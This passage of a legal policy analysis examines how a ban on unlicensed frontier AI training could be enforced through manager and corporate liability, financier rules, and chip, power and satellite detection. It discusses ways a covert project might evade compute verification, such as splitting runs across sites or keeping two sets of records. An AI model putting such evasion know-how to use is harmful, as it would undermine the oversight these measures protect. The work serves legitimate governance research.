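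The main objection is that this punishes people without fault. Judge Arlen Beam, dissenting, described the DeCosters' behaviour as "almost wholly nonculpable conduct". Business groups had told the court that due process rules out prison for a strict liability offence, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*. Murphy replied that the DeCosters were being punished for failing to use their power to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did.

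Her reply is convincing for managers who had a warning, as Park and the DeCosters did, but much weaker for a manager who took every reasonable precaution and still missed something. Judge Raymond Gruender, who cast the deciding vote, avoided this problem by reading *Park* as requiring negligence, so that the doctrine punishes a real, if modest, fault. The dissenting justices in *Park* had read it the same way.

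However, it can't support long prison sentences. Murphy relied on the offence's one-year maximum, and contrasted it with a case in which another appeals court had found a two-year felony too severe without proof of a guilty mind. The 20-year maximum in S. 5493 would far exceed that limit. An AI law could instead create a misdemeanour for managers who negligently fail to prevent an illegal run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example costs about $15 million. The head of a 50-person company would struggle to explain how she missed that, but the head of a company that spends billions on compute might be believed if she said she hadn't noticed, unless someone had warned her.

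### Naming the responsible person in advance

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20.

Prosecutors have rarely relied on this offence. In its first major test, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, on all 36 counts, even though all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to joining the fraud. The certificate adds little because a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew, and a prosecutor who can prove that knowledge can usually prove ordinary fraud too. Shareholders also sued Scrushy in a civil court, where the burden of proof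 is lower, and in 2009 a judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This standard is close to the negligence reading of *Park*, but it does not carry a prison term.

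In its first seven years, the regime appears to have led to fines for only two senior bankers. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to unmask a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, was fined about £82,000 in 2023 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate crime that carries up to seven years in prison, but no prosecution has become public.

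Managers may well have become more careful because their names are on a document, and that change would not show up in these figures. But if the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, as research on ordinary crime suggests, so few cases are unlikely to deter anyone.

Certification might work better for AI than for accounting, because the facts are simpler. An executive could sign a quarterly list of every large training run, with the chips used and the total compute. An executive who left out a 40-day run on 8,000 chips would find it harder to claim a difference of opinion than one who gave an optimistic estimate of future revenue. Having to sign would also give an honest executive a reason to check the list.

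### The directors of IG Farben

In 1947 and 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 directors and managers of IG Farben, a German chemical company that had used concentration camp prisoners to build a factory at Auschwitz. An unlicensed training run is not comparable to those crimes, but the judges had to decide how far guilt extends through a large organisation, and their answer varied by charge.

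| Count | Charge | Convicted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning and waging aggressive war | 0 of 23 | They followed state policy without making it, and nobody proved that they knew Hitler's plans |
| 2 | Plunder in occupied countries | 9 of 23 | These nine had personally taken part in seizing property |
| 3 | Slave labour and mass murder | 5 of 23 | These five had taken the initiative in using forced labour |
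| 4 | Membership of the SS | 0 of 3 | Their membership was nominal or fell outside the ban |
| 5 | Conspiracy to wage aggressive war | 0 of 23 | The same as for count 1 |

On the first count, the judges worried that if they convicted industrialists who had only followed, they would have no logical reason to spare ordinary Germans. They held that only people near the top of the state could be guilty of the war itself. On slave labour, they judged each man by what he had done. They convicted Otto Ambros, a director who had helped choose the Auschwitz site, and Walther Dürrfeld, who managed its construction. They acquitted other directors who had accepted forced workers under government production quotas, because refusing would have been dangerous.

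Judge Paul Hebert dissented on the third count. He argued that using forced labour was company policy and that the directors who went along with it shared responsibility. His argument resembles the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but he would have applied it to one of the gravest crimes. The majority's approach is safer when the penalty is a long prison sentence. Under it, the research lead and a chief executive who approved the run would be guilty, but a director who had only sat on the board would not.

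The tribunal also acquitted three directors who oversaw a part-owned company that sold Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, because the prosecution had not proved they knew about the killings. Two years earlier, a British court in Hamburg had tried three men from a firm that distributed the gas. It sentenced the owner and his deputy to death and acquitted their technician, who had no influence over the sales. The data-centre technician could make the same defence.

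### Penalties other than prison

The Farben sentences ranged from 18 months to eight years, and all the convicted men were free by 1951. In 1956 one of them, Fritz ter Meer, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, a successor company, which a ban from the industry would have prevented.

Such bans already exist in the drug industry. The FDA must permanently bar anyone convicted of a felony connected with drug approval from working for a drug company in any capacity. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. They avoided prison but paid $34.5 million between them, and the US health department excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. An appeals court later agreed that the department could exclude them, but found that it had not justified the 12-year term and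 ordered it to reconsider.

AI researchers need no licence, so a government could not bar them by revoking one. It would have to keep a register of banned people and make employers check it. Even a short register might matter, because few people can lead a frontier project. An annotation to *Article IX* of MIRI's draft treaty cites David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory in 2025, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. But a banned researcher would have no lawful AI career left to protect, and a covert project might be the only place that would hire her.

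Pay is easier to take away. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the government recover executives' bonuses and profits on shares when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts. In 2007 William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to a $468 million settlement over backdated stock options, most of it in forfeited pay and options, and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. AI companies pay many senior staff largely in shares, so forfeiture could cost these staff far more than an ordinary fine.

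Judges can already take a defendant's passport before trial and restrict travel after release. *Article IX* would allow monitoring of the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on adjacent ones. The draft classes this as verification rather than punishment, but it would apply to people who had broken no law. US courts would probably strike down an outright travel ban on such a group. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of Communist organisations, partly because it applied regardless of what each member knew or why they wanted to travel.

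### Accidents, safety research and resignation

The draft treaty does not promise immunity to a researcher who accidentally makes a forbidden discovery and reports it. Without some immunity, a duty to report would be hard to enforce in the United States. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant incriminating himself. Congress then barred prosecutors from using such registrations as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971.

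An AI law could similarly bar prosecutors from using a researcher's report, or anything it led them to, while letting them use evidence they found independently, so that confessing would not give a guilty researcher full immunity. Under a related scheme in American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, but those who broke a rule deliberately cannot.

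Some safety researchers deliberately build dangerous traits into AI models. A team might train a small model to deceive people in order to test whether its methods can detect the deception, and the ability to deceive humans is one of the traits S. 5493 lists. Exempting anything called "safety research" would encourage covert projects to use that label. US drug law lets scientists work with otherwise banned substances if they register first and, for the most restricted drugs, get approval for their study. An AI agency could approve experiments in the same way, with a compute limit for each, though waiting for approval would delay safety research.

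Suppose the engineer resigns in the second week. If she had just learned that the run was illegal, she has probably committed no crime. But if she knew from the start, she is still liable for conspiracy, because that crime was complete once she had joined and someone had acted on the plan. Withdrawing can free her from responsibility for what the others do later, but in *Smith v. United States* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled that the defendant must prove withdrawal and said that merely ceasing to take part is not enough.

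This gives her little reason to leave. A law could drop all charges against junior staff who quit and tell the authorities before a training run is finished. A few guilty people would escape punishment, but the project would lose people it needs while the authorities could still stop it. The law should also cancel contract terms that make leaving expensive. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

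## How can companies and their financiers be sanctioned?

A covert project that loses an engineer can hire another as long as the company behind it keeps its money, chips and models. Sanctions on the company can take these away, and sanctions on financiers can make them harder to replace. But the law first needs a rule for deciding when an employee's offence is also the company's.

### When an employee's crime becomes the company's

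US federal law makes it fairly easy to prosecute a company for an employee's crime. According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a company is liable if the employee acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. The company need not have profited, and it can be guilty even if its policy forbade the conduct. In one case, a company argued that an employee had acted out of personal ambition. The court replied that his career depended on the company doing well, so he had also acted for its benefit.

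Suppose the research lead in the two-data-centre example hid the illegal run from the chief executive. The company would still be guilty, because training models was the research lead's job and the company would own the result. Convicting the company would be harder if one employee tracked the compute at the first site, another tracked it at the second, and nobody added the totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013) describes the law as less certain when a case depends on the combined knowledge of several employees. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to keep a single running total of the compute used for each model.

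English law used to hold a company guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains. Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes in 2023. Since 29 June 2026, under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation is guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. The research lead would probably qualify, but the engineer would not.

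The UK's "failure to prevent" offences apply whatever the offender's rank. Under the newest, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors need not show that managers knew of the fraud, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024). The offence took effect in September 2025 and follows earlier ones for bribery and tax evasion, as Travers Smith's *Failure to prevent fraud guidance published* (2024) notes.

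Parliament could create an offence for illegal AI training similar to failure to prevent fraud, but it should not copy that offence's size limits. CMS's *Failure to prevent fraud offence* explains that an organisation is covered if it meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. A laboratory with 50 staff, £1 billion from investors and nothing to sell meets only the assets test, so it would not be covered. A limit based on chips or compute would work better.

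The US and UK rules also give companies different reasons to police themselves. In the United States, a company can be guilty however good its controls are, so an internal investigation may mostly produce evidence against it. To reduce this problem, prosecutors promise not to seek a guilty plea from a company that promptly reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating factors. But the company cannot enforce that promise in court. Under the UK offence, having reasonable procedures is a legal defence, which gives companies a stronger incentive to adopt them. For an AI developer, these procedures might include central approval of large training runs and usage logs that the engineers on those runs cannot edit.

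### Fines and surrendered profits

A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but turnover may be a poor measure of what an AI developer hopes to gain. A laboratory without a product has no turnover, which is why the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million matters. The Congressional Research Service reports that US sentencing guidelines call for a fine large enough to take all the assets of a company that operates mainly for criminal purposes or by criminal means, if the statutory maximum allows it.

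Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. This suggests shareholders don't regard them as a serious loss, although the price may have fallen earlier, when the investigation became public. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* reports that, over roughly a decade, US companies became less likely to face prosecution while fines grew. If the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, this change probably weakened deterrence.

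Coffee suggested in 1981 that companies could pay fines in newly issued shares. This would be a suitable way to fine AI developers, many of which are worth far more than the cash they hold. A company with $10 billion in cash and a market value of $500 billion could hand over shares worth $50 billion without closing a data centre. But the state would then own part of a company it is supposed to police, and would profit if the company's models succeeded.

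Courts can also make an offender surrender its profits, a remedy called disgorgement. On its own, this is a poor deterrent. If the company gains G and has a probability p of being caught, its average gain after disgorgement is

(1 − p)G

If the penalty only takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules, the company can still expect to gain unless punishment is certain. With a 5% chance of punishment, it keeps 95% of the gain on average. A developer may also not have made any profit by the time investigators arrive, because its gain is the model.

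### Deleting the model

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used settlements to make companies delete models. One of the clearest examples is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to comply, and that it confirmed the deletion to the FTC in January 2022.

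The FTC went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it accused of using facial recognition on shoppers unfairly. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review on the legal website Jotwell, Rite Aid had to delete its own models and instruct third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* explains that deletion is meant to stop a business from continuing to profit from models it built improperly.

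Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, criticises the FTC's approach in *The Deletion Remedy*. Kaminski summarises his complaint as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of illegal data means an entire model must be deleted. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how much of the model's value came from the illegal data, how culpable the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. His objection is strong for a language model trained mostly on lawful data but much weaker for a model trained in an illegal run, because the whole model is then a product of the offence. If the run crossed a compute limit only in its last week, a court could let the company keep a copy saved before it crossed the limit.

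Kaminski also discusses Christina Lee, who thinks some deletion orders are really product recalls. Regulators can order a recall because a product is dangerous, even if nobody did anything wrong, and can start with milder steps such as a warning or repair. This approach would suit cases where a developer's model unexpectedly turned out to have a banned ability.

In principle, deletion removes the whole gain from an illegal run, but someone has to find every copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the developer has published the weights, no order can recover every copy. A company that keeps its code and notes can also retrain the model, which in the two-data-centre example would take 40 days and cost about $15 million. Deletion works better if the company also loses access to the chips.

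### Licences, chips, contracts and monitors

The case of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how quickly losing access to chips can hurt a company. In 2017 ZTE agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion for illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. The US Commerce Department later found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and in April 2018 it barred American companies from supplying ZTE. Within a month, ZTE said it had stopped its main business operations. President Trump then intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

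A similar ban could stop an AI developer from expanding, and a developer that rented its chips could lose access to them the same day. Chips that a developer already owned would keep working, so an inspector would have to seal or remove them. The ZTE case also shows that a sanction strong enough to close a large company may attract political pressure to lift it.

Revoking licences would most strongly deter companies with a lawful business to protect, but it would not deter a laboratory that never applied for a licence.

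Exclusion from public contracts would matter less to the largest developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if OpenAI had received the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. Federal exclusions normally last no more than three years and are officially meant to protect the government, not to punish.

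A monitor is an independent person who works inside a company to check that it complies with a court order or settlement. Monitoring makes the next offence more likely to be caught, so a much smaller fine can deter it. A monitor at an AI company would need to read its logs of computing jobs and compare them with its electricity and cloud bills. The company usually pays the monitor, and the monitor's reports often stay confidential, so outsiders have trouble judging whether monitors are effective.

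### Arthur Andersen and the corporate death penalty

S. 5493 would let courts dissolve companies that break its rules. State law already allows dissolution for serious abuse, but judges are reluctant to order it. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state's attorney general seek to dissolve the National Rifle Association over alleged looting by its executives. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the association and its members, not the public, and that milder remedies were available. An illegal attempt to build superintelligence would make a stronger case for public harm. But dissolution cannot cost a company's owners more than the company is worth, so it deters them no better than the largest fine the company could pay.

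Opponents of prosecuting companies often point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. Prosecutors offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would eventually drop the charges if the firm met certain terms. Andersen refused repeatedly, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. In June 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice after a six-week trial. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes the trial and the firm's publicity campaign.

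The court fined Andersen $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. But Andersen had also agreed to stop auditing public companies, which effectively ended its business. Ainslie, in *Indicting corporations revisited*, reports that about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. The firm had employed 85,000 worldwide, according to PropertyCasualty360's *A business world massacre* (2014). In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not properly told the jury what wrongful intent the crime required.

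Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested whether convictions generally destroy companies. He used a database of convicted organisations to follow publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the results from his 2012 draft:

| What happened to the company | Number |
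|---|---|
| Still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or acquired on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |
| Total convicted | 51 |

This is good evidence that a conviction is not usually fatal, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If convictions destroyed 5% of such companies, a sample of 51 would still contain no failures about 7% of the time. Prosecutors may also have spared the most fragile companies by offering them deferred prosecution agreements. Andersen, as a partnership, would not have been in a sample of listed companies.

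Markoff accepts that a conviction can destroy a company if it threatens the company's core business, and would keep deferred prosecution agreements for those cases. An auditor, for example, needs permission to audit and clients who trust it, and could lose both if convicted. A frontier developer would be in a similar position if a conviction meant losing its licence or its chips. Lawmakers can therefore choose how dangerous a conviction is by deciding what else the company loses.

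Andersen's collapse also helped economists estimate how much corporate fraud goes unnoticed, because its former clients faced closer scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, concluded that only a third of frauds normally come to light. At that rate, a fine has to be more than three times the gain to deter fraud, even if every detected fraud is punished. Covert AI training may well be harder to detect than fraud at a listed company, whose accounts are public.

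### What is left after a dissolution

In an ordinary dissolution, liquidators sell the company's assets, pay its creditors and give anything left to the shareholders. If the company is an AI developer, they would normally try to sell its model weights to the highest bidder. Similarly, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data became part of a $305 million sale. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, S. 5493 provides for government supervision when a superintelligence is destroyed. But a convicted developer may also own lawful models that hospitals and other businesses use every day.

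A judge could appoint a receiver to take control of the company, secure every copy of its models' weights and decide with the regulator which models to destroy. Customers would get time to move to another supplier. The receiver could sell the company's own chips only to licensed buyers, and would have to return rented chips to their owners, who could rent them out again.

If an AI company were dissolved, its staff would be free to take their knowledge elsewhere. After Andersen's indictment, former partners founded Huron Consulting, and more than 700 other employees moved to a new firm called Protiviti. If AI researchers did the same, one project known to the government could become several unknown ones. Personal bans on the people responsible would be more useful here than dissolution alone.

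Much of the loss from dissolving a company would fall on people who had no part in the offence. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company, so dissolving OpenAI would also take money from charity. That month, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. If a company broke the law before such a sale, some of the people responsible could keep the proceeds while the buyers lost their investment.

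Khanna, a law professor, argues that companies sometimes accept corporate criminal laws because those laws divert prosecutions away from managers. He thinks lawmakers who want more deterrence should rely more on civil penalties for companies and on liability for managers. This seems like the right starting point for illegal AI training, with dissolution kept for companies that exist mainly to break the law or won't stop breaking it.

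### What a financier has to know

Like anyone else who helps with a crime, investors and lenders are normally guilty of a company's crime only if they know about it and intend it to succeed. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone who owns all of a company's shares can be guilty of aiding the company's crime, but ownership alone is not enough. A ban on funding like the one in S. 5493 could make the payment itself an offence, so prosecutors would not need to prove that the funder aided the company's crime.

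US law on terrorist financing already punishes funders under two standards of knowledge. One set of offences covers people who provide money knowing or intending that it will pay for terrorist crimes. Another covers anyone who knowingly supports an organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. For this second set, the donor must know about the designation or the group's terrorism, but does not have to know what the money will buy, because a donation for a hospital can free other money for weapons.

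A company can break these rules without sharing a terrorist group's aims. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support Islamic State and another armed group. It had paid them about $6 million to keep its factory in Syria running. The penalty was about $778 million, more than ten times the roughly $70 million in sales the scheme brought in.

A government could publish a list of banned AI projects, and nobody who funded one afterwards could credibly plead ignorance. This would work even if investigators could not reach a project, but they would have to find it first.

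The rules on financing weapons of mass destruction, known as proliferation financing, rely even more on lists. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells countries to make terrorist financing a crime. For proliferation financing, it mainly requires them to freeze the assets of people and organisations listed by the UN Security Council. Countries may punish violations with civil or administrative penalties. Since 2020, the FATF has also expected countries and financial firms to assess the risk that someone will evade these sanctions. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw financing for armed groups that seek weapons of mass destruction.

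### Why banks miss proliferation financing

In 2025 the FATF reported that only 16% of the countries assessed were effectively enforcing its rules on proliferation sanctions. Prosecutions appear to be rare outside the United States, and one from Singapore shows how hard they can be to win. In 2016 a court fined Chinpo Shipping S$180,000, partly for paying about US$72,000 towards a North Korean ship's passage through the Panama Canal. The ship had been caught carrying hidden Cuban weapons. A higher court overturned the proliferation conviction in 2017 because prosecutors had not shown that the payment could have contributed to a nuclear programme, leaving only a conviction for running an unlicensed money-transfer business.

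Chinpo made 605 transfers, worth about US$40 million, for North Korean customers over about four years. It stopped putting ships' names on the bank's forms because they led to questions. A bank usually sees the names of the payer and recipient, and perhaps a vague description of the goods. Screening those names against a list does not help if the payer is a new front company. In 2020 US prosecutors accused a network of North Korean and Chinese bankers of moving at least $2.5 billion through more than 250 such companies.

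A bank would find a covert AI project even harder to recognise than a purchase of missile parts. Missile parts can appear on a list of controlled goods, but a payment for cloud computing looks the same whether the customer is simulating the weather or training a banned model.

### From the controlling owner to the index fund

Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Investments must be reported from 10^23 FLOP. The rules cover most purchases of shares in private companies but exempt index funds, publicly traded shares and ordinary loans that give the lender no rights like an owner's. They treat investors who had "reason to know" a fact as knowing it, and the Treasury can count a failure to make a reasonable inquiry against them. Wilful violations can lead to 20 years in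 prison.

A domestic ban could also ask more of financiers who can see or control more:

| Financier | What it can usually find out | Possible basis for liability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling owner | Budgets, plans and internal records | Knowing about the run, or recklessly failing to stop it |
| Venture investor | Board papers and spending, if it has a board seat | Knowledge, or consciously ignoring warning signs |
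| Lender | Accounts and collateral, which may include the chips | Knowledge, or taking part in management |
| Cloud or chip supplier paid in shares | Number of chips, hours used and some network traffic | Knowledge, or failing to check and report unusually large jobs |
| Passive index fund | Public information | Keeping or buying shares after an official order to sell |

An owner's liability depends more on control than on the size of the stake. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company can be liable if it runs the polluting plant, but not merely because it owns the polluter. An AI law could apply the same distinction to a founder who holds few shares but appoints the board.

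A computing supplier paid in shares gains from the model's success as well as from the chip-hours it sells, so it has more reason not to ask questions. It may also see more of the training than the company's directors do. But existing law makes suppliers hard to sue. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by providing the group with the same services as everyone else. A specific duty to report large computing jobs would be easier to enforce than a general ban on helping companies break the restrictions.

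An index fund usually buys shares from other investors, so its purchase gives the company no new money. The fund has little reason to investigate hundreds of companies, and punishing it for failing to do so would achieve little. Ordering funds to sell their shares in a company that broke the restrictions would make it harder for that company to raise money later. In 2020, the US government similarly barred Americans from trading in the shares of listed Chinese companies with alleged military ties and gave existing investors time to sell.

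### What an AI investor could check

Before investing, a venture fund could ask for a list of every large training run, with dates, chips and total compute, and compare it with the company's cloud bills. In the two-data-centre example, the fund would find about $15 million of "weather simulation" at a company with no weather customers. It could also ask who owns the chips, whether any subsidiary rents more, and whether the regulator has approved the next run.

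A fund's investment contract could require the company to stay below the legal limit unless it has a permit, and to let an outside engineer inspect its logs. Paying in stages would let the fund stop if the company's answers changed. These terms would not catch a company that carefully kept two sets of records, but they would make it difficult for an investor to claim later that nobody could have known about the violation.

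The law should also give investors a reason to report what they find. The Department of Justice generally declines to prosecute a company that buys another, discovers through its checks that the acquired company committed a crime, and reports it within 180 days of the purchase. The buyer must also fix the problem, normally within a year, and give up any illegal profits. This policy does not cover investors who buy only a small stake, but an AI law could protect them too. In a covert training case, 180 days would be far too long, and the department already expects faster disclosure where national security is at risk.

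The strongest objection to investor liability is that cautious financiers would avoid lawful AI companies too. In 1990, a federal appeals court suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable for a borrower's pollution if it was able to influence how the borrower handled waste. American banks reacted with this kind of caution. In a survey by the American Bankers Association, more than half of the banks said they had turned down borrowers over possible environmental liability. Congress changed the law in 1996 so that lenders were generally not liable unless they actually took part in management.

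If a vague rule deterred investors, AI laboratories without a steady income would be especially vulnerable because they depend on outside money. Large technology companies could keep funding research from their profits, so the rule might strengthen them. Lawmakers could limit the damage by listing the required checks, protecting investors who carry them out in good faith, and applying the rule only above a certain compute budget. Spending $1 million on checks would equal 0.2% of a $500 million investment. The checks would not affect a project funded solely by a billionaire or a government, because no outside investor would be involved.

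## How would covert training be found through chips and data centres?

A frontier training run is a large industrial operation. By late 2025 the biggest runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100 chips almost four months at half their peak speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of that many chips at about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Someone has to buy the chips, put up a building, connect it to a power supply and remove the heat. Sellers, builders and utilities will usually have records of this work, and some of it is visible from above.

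A covert training run would probably be smaller. The 10,000 H100s that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about three weeks draw about 10 MW, and investigators would have to find them during a boom in data-centre construction. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

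### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. According to MIRI, TSMC probably makes most AI chips in only two or three plants. Inspectors there could install cameras, count components at each stage of production, and check that the factory destroys defective parts. China's growing chip industry would need the same inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production at any plant they could not monitor.

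Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Sales records show who owns them much more reliably than where they are. The research organisation Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them. It looked only for large sites and had no legal power to demand answers, so a government should be able to locate more.

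Trade records can show where a shipment went. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in Hong Kong and mainland China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which is equivalent to around 450 chips at $30,000 each. Such specific evidence can start a criminal case, but it covers only a tiny part of the trade.

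A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one missing chip. The sample size needed for that chance hardly depends on how many chips the owner has. But some chips will be missing because they broke and were thrown away, and sampling the registry can't reveal chips that were never registered.

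Chips could also report their location. The think tank CNAS (2025) suggests that the US government require foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. One way is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This works only while the key that identifies the chip stays secret.

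### Heat, electricity and a knock on the door

Satellite images can reveal a data centre's cooling equipment. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building that small stands out. Thermal images can also show that the building is giving off heat, which suggests the equipment is running.

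Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that the 10 MW figure is based on this one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. But smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so better cameras may not help much.

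Electricity records can also help investigators find data centres, which draw nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while offices use much more by day than at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. Investigators usually need the utility's cooperation to see these records, but they can use satellite images without anyone's permission.

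Both methods will get weaker as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt is growing about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, work that takes 10 MW today will take about 2.4 MW in three years, well below the size at which the satellite test succeeded.

Because none of these clues shows what is inside a building, the draft treaty relies on challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, whether or not the owner has declared them. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and copy the computers' logs. A visit can prove that an undeclared cluster exists, but inspectors need a reason to choose that building.

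### Checking what declared chips are doing

In the earlier example of a run split between two data centres, an inspector could have found both buildings and still believed they were running weather simulations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into four claims: that the operator did the computing it declared, that this computing obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large undeclared cluster exists.

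Inspectors can check the third claim by comparing the chip time an operator declares with the chip time actually used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that account for 6 million of these, but power meters show that the chips were busy all month. The undeclared 1.2 million chip-hours, at half of peak speed, come to about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the draft treaty's limit. To test whether the declared jobs are genuine, inspectors can rerun random pieces of them on computers they trust and compare the results.

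Small measurement errors add up at large sites. A 5% metering error at a site with 100,000 H100s could leave almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained over a year. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors suit rules that can tolerate a fairly wide margin of error. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a technical post, similarly predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training compute, will not be enough.

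Monitoring network cables could provide more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable connecting a cluster to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. An auditor can't read the data from the hash, but can later demand the original and check that it matches, so the operator can't substitute different data undetected. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that tapping the outer connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the connections between chips inside would probably have to be introduced in phases, because those connections carry far more data.

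Chips could also keep signed records of the code and data they process. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors can also have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, a crude option that needs no new technology. MIRI notes that this is technically straightforward but wastes the chips.

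### What is ready now

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
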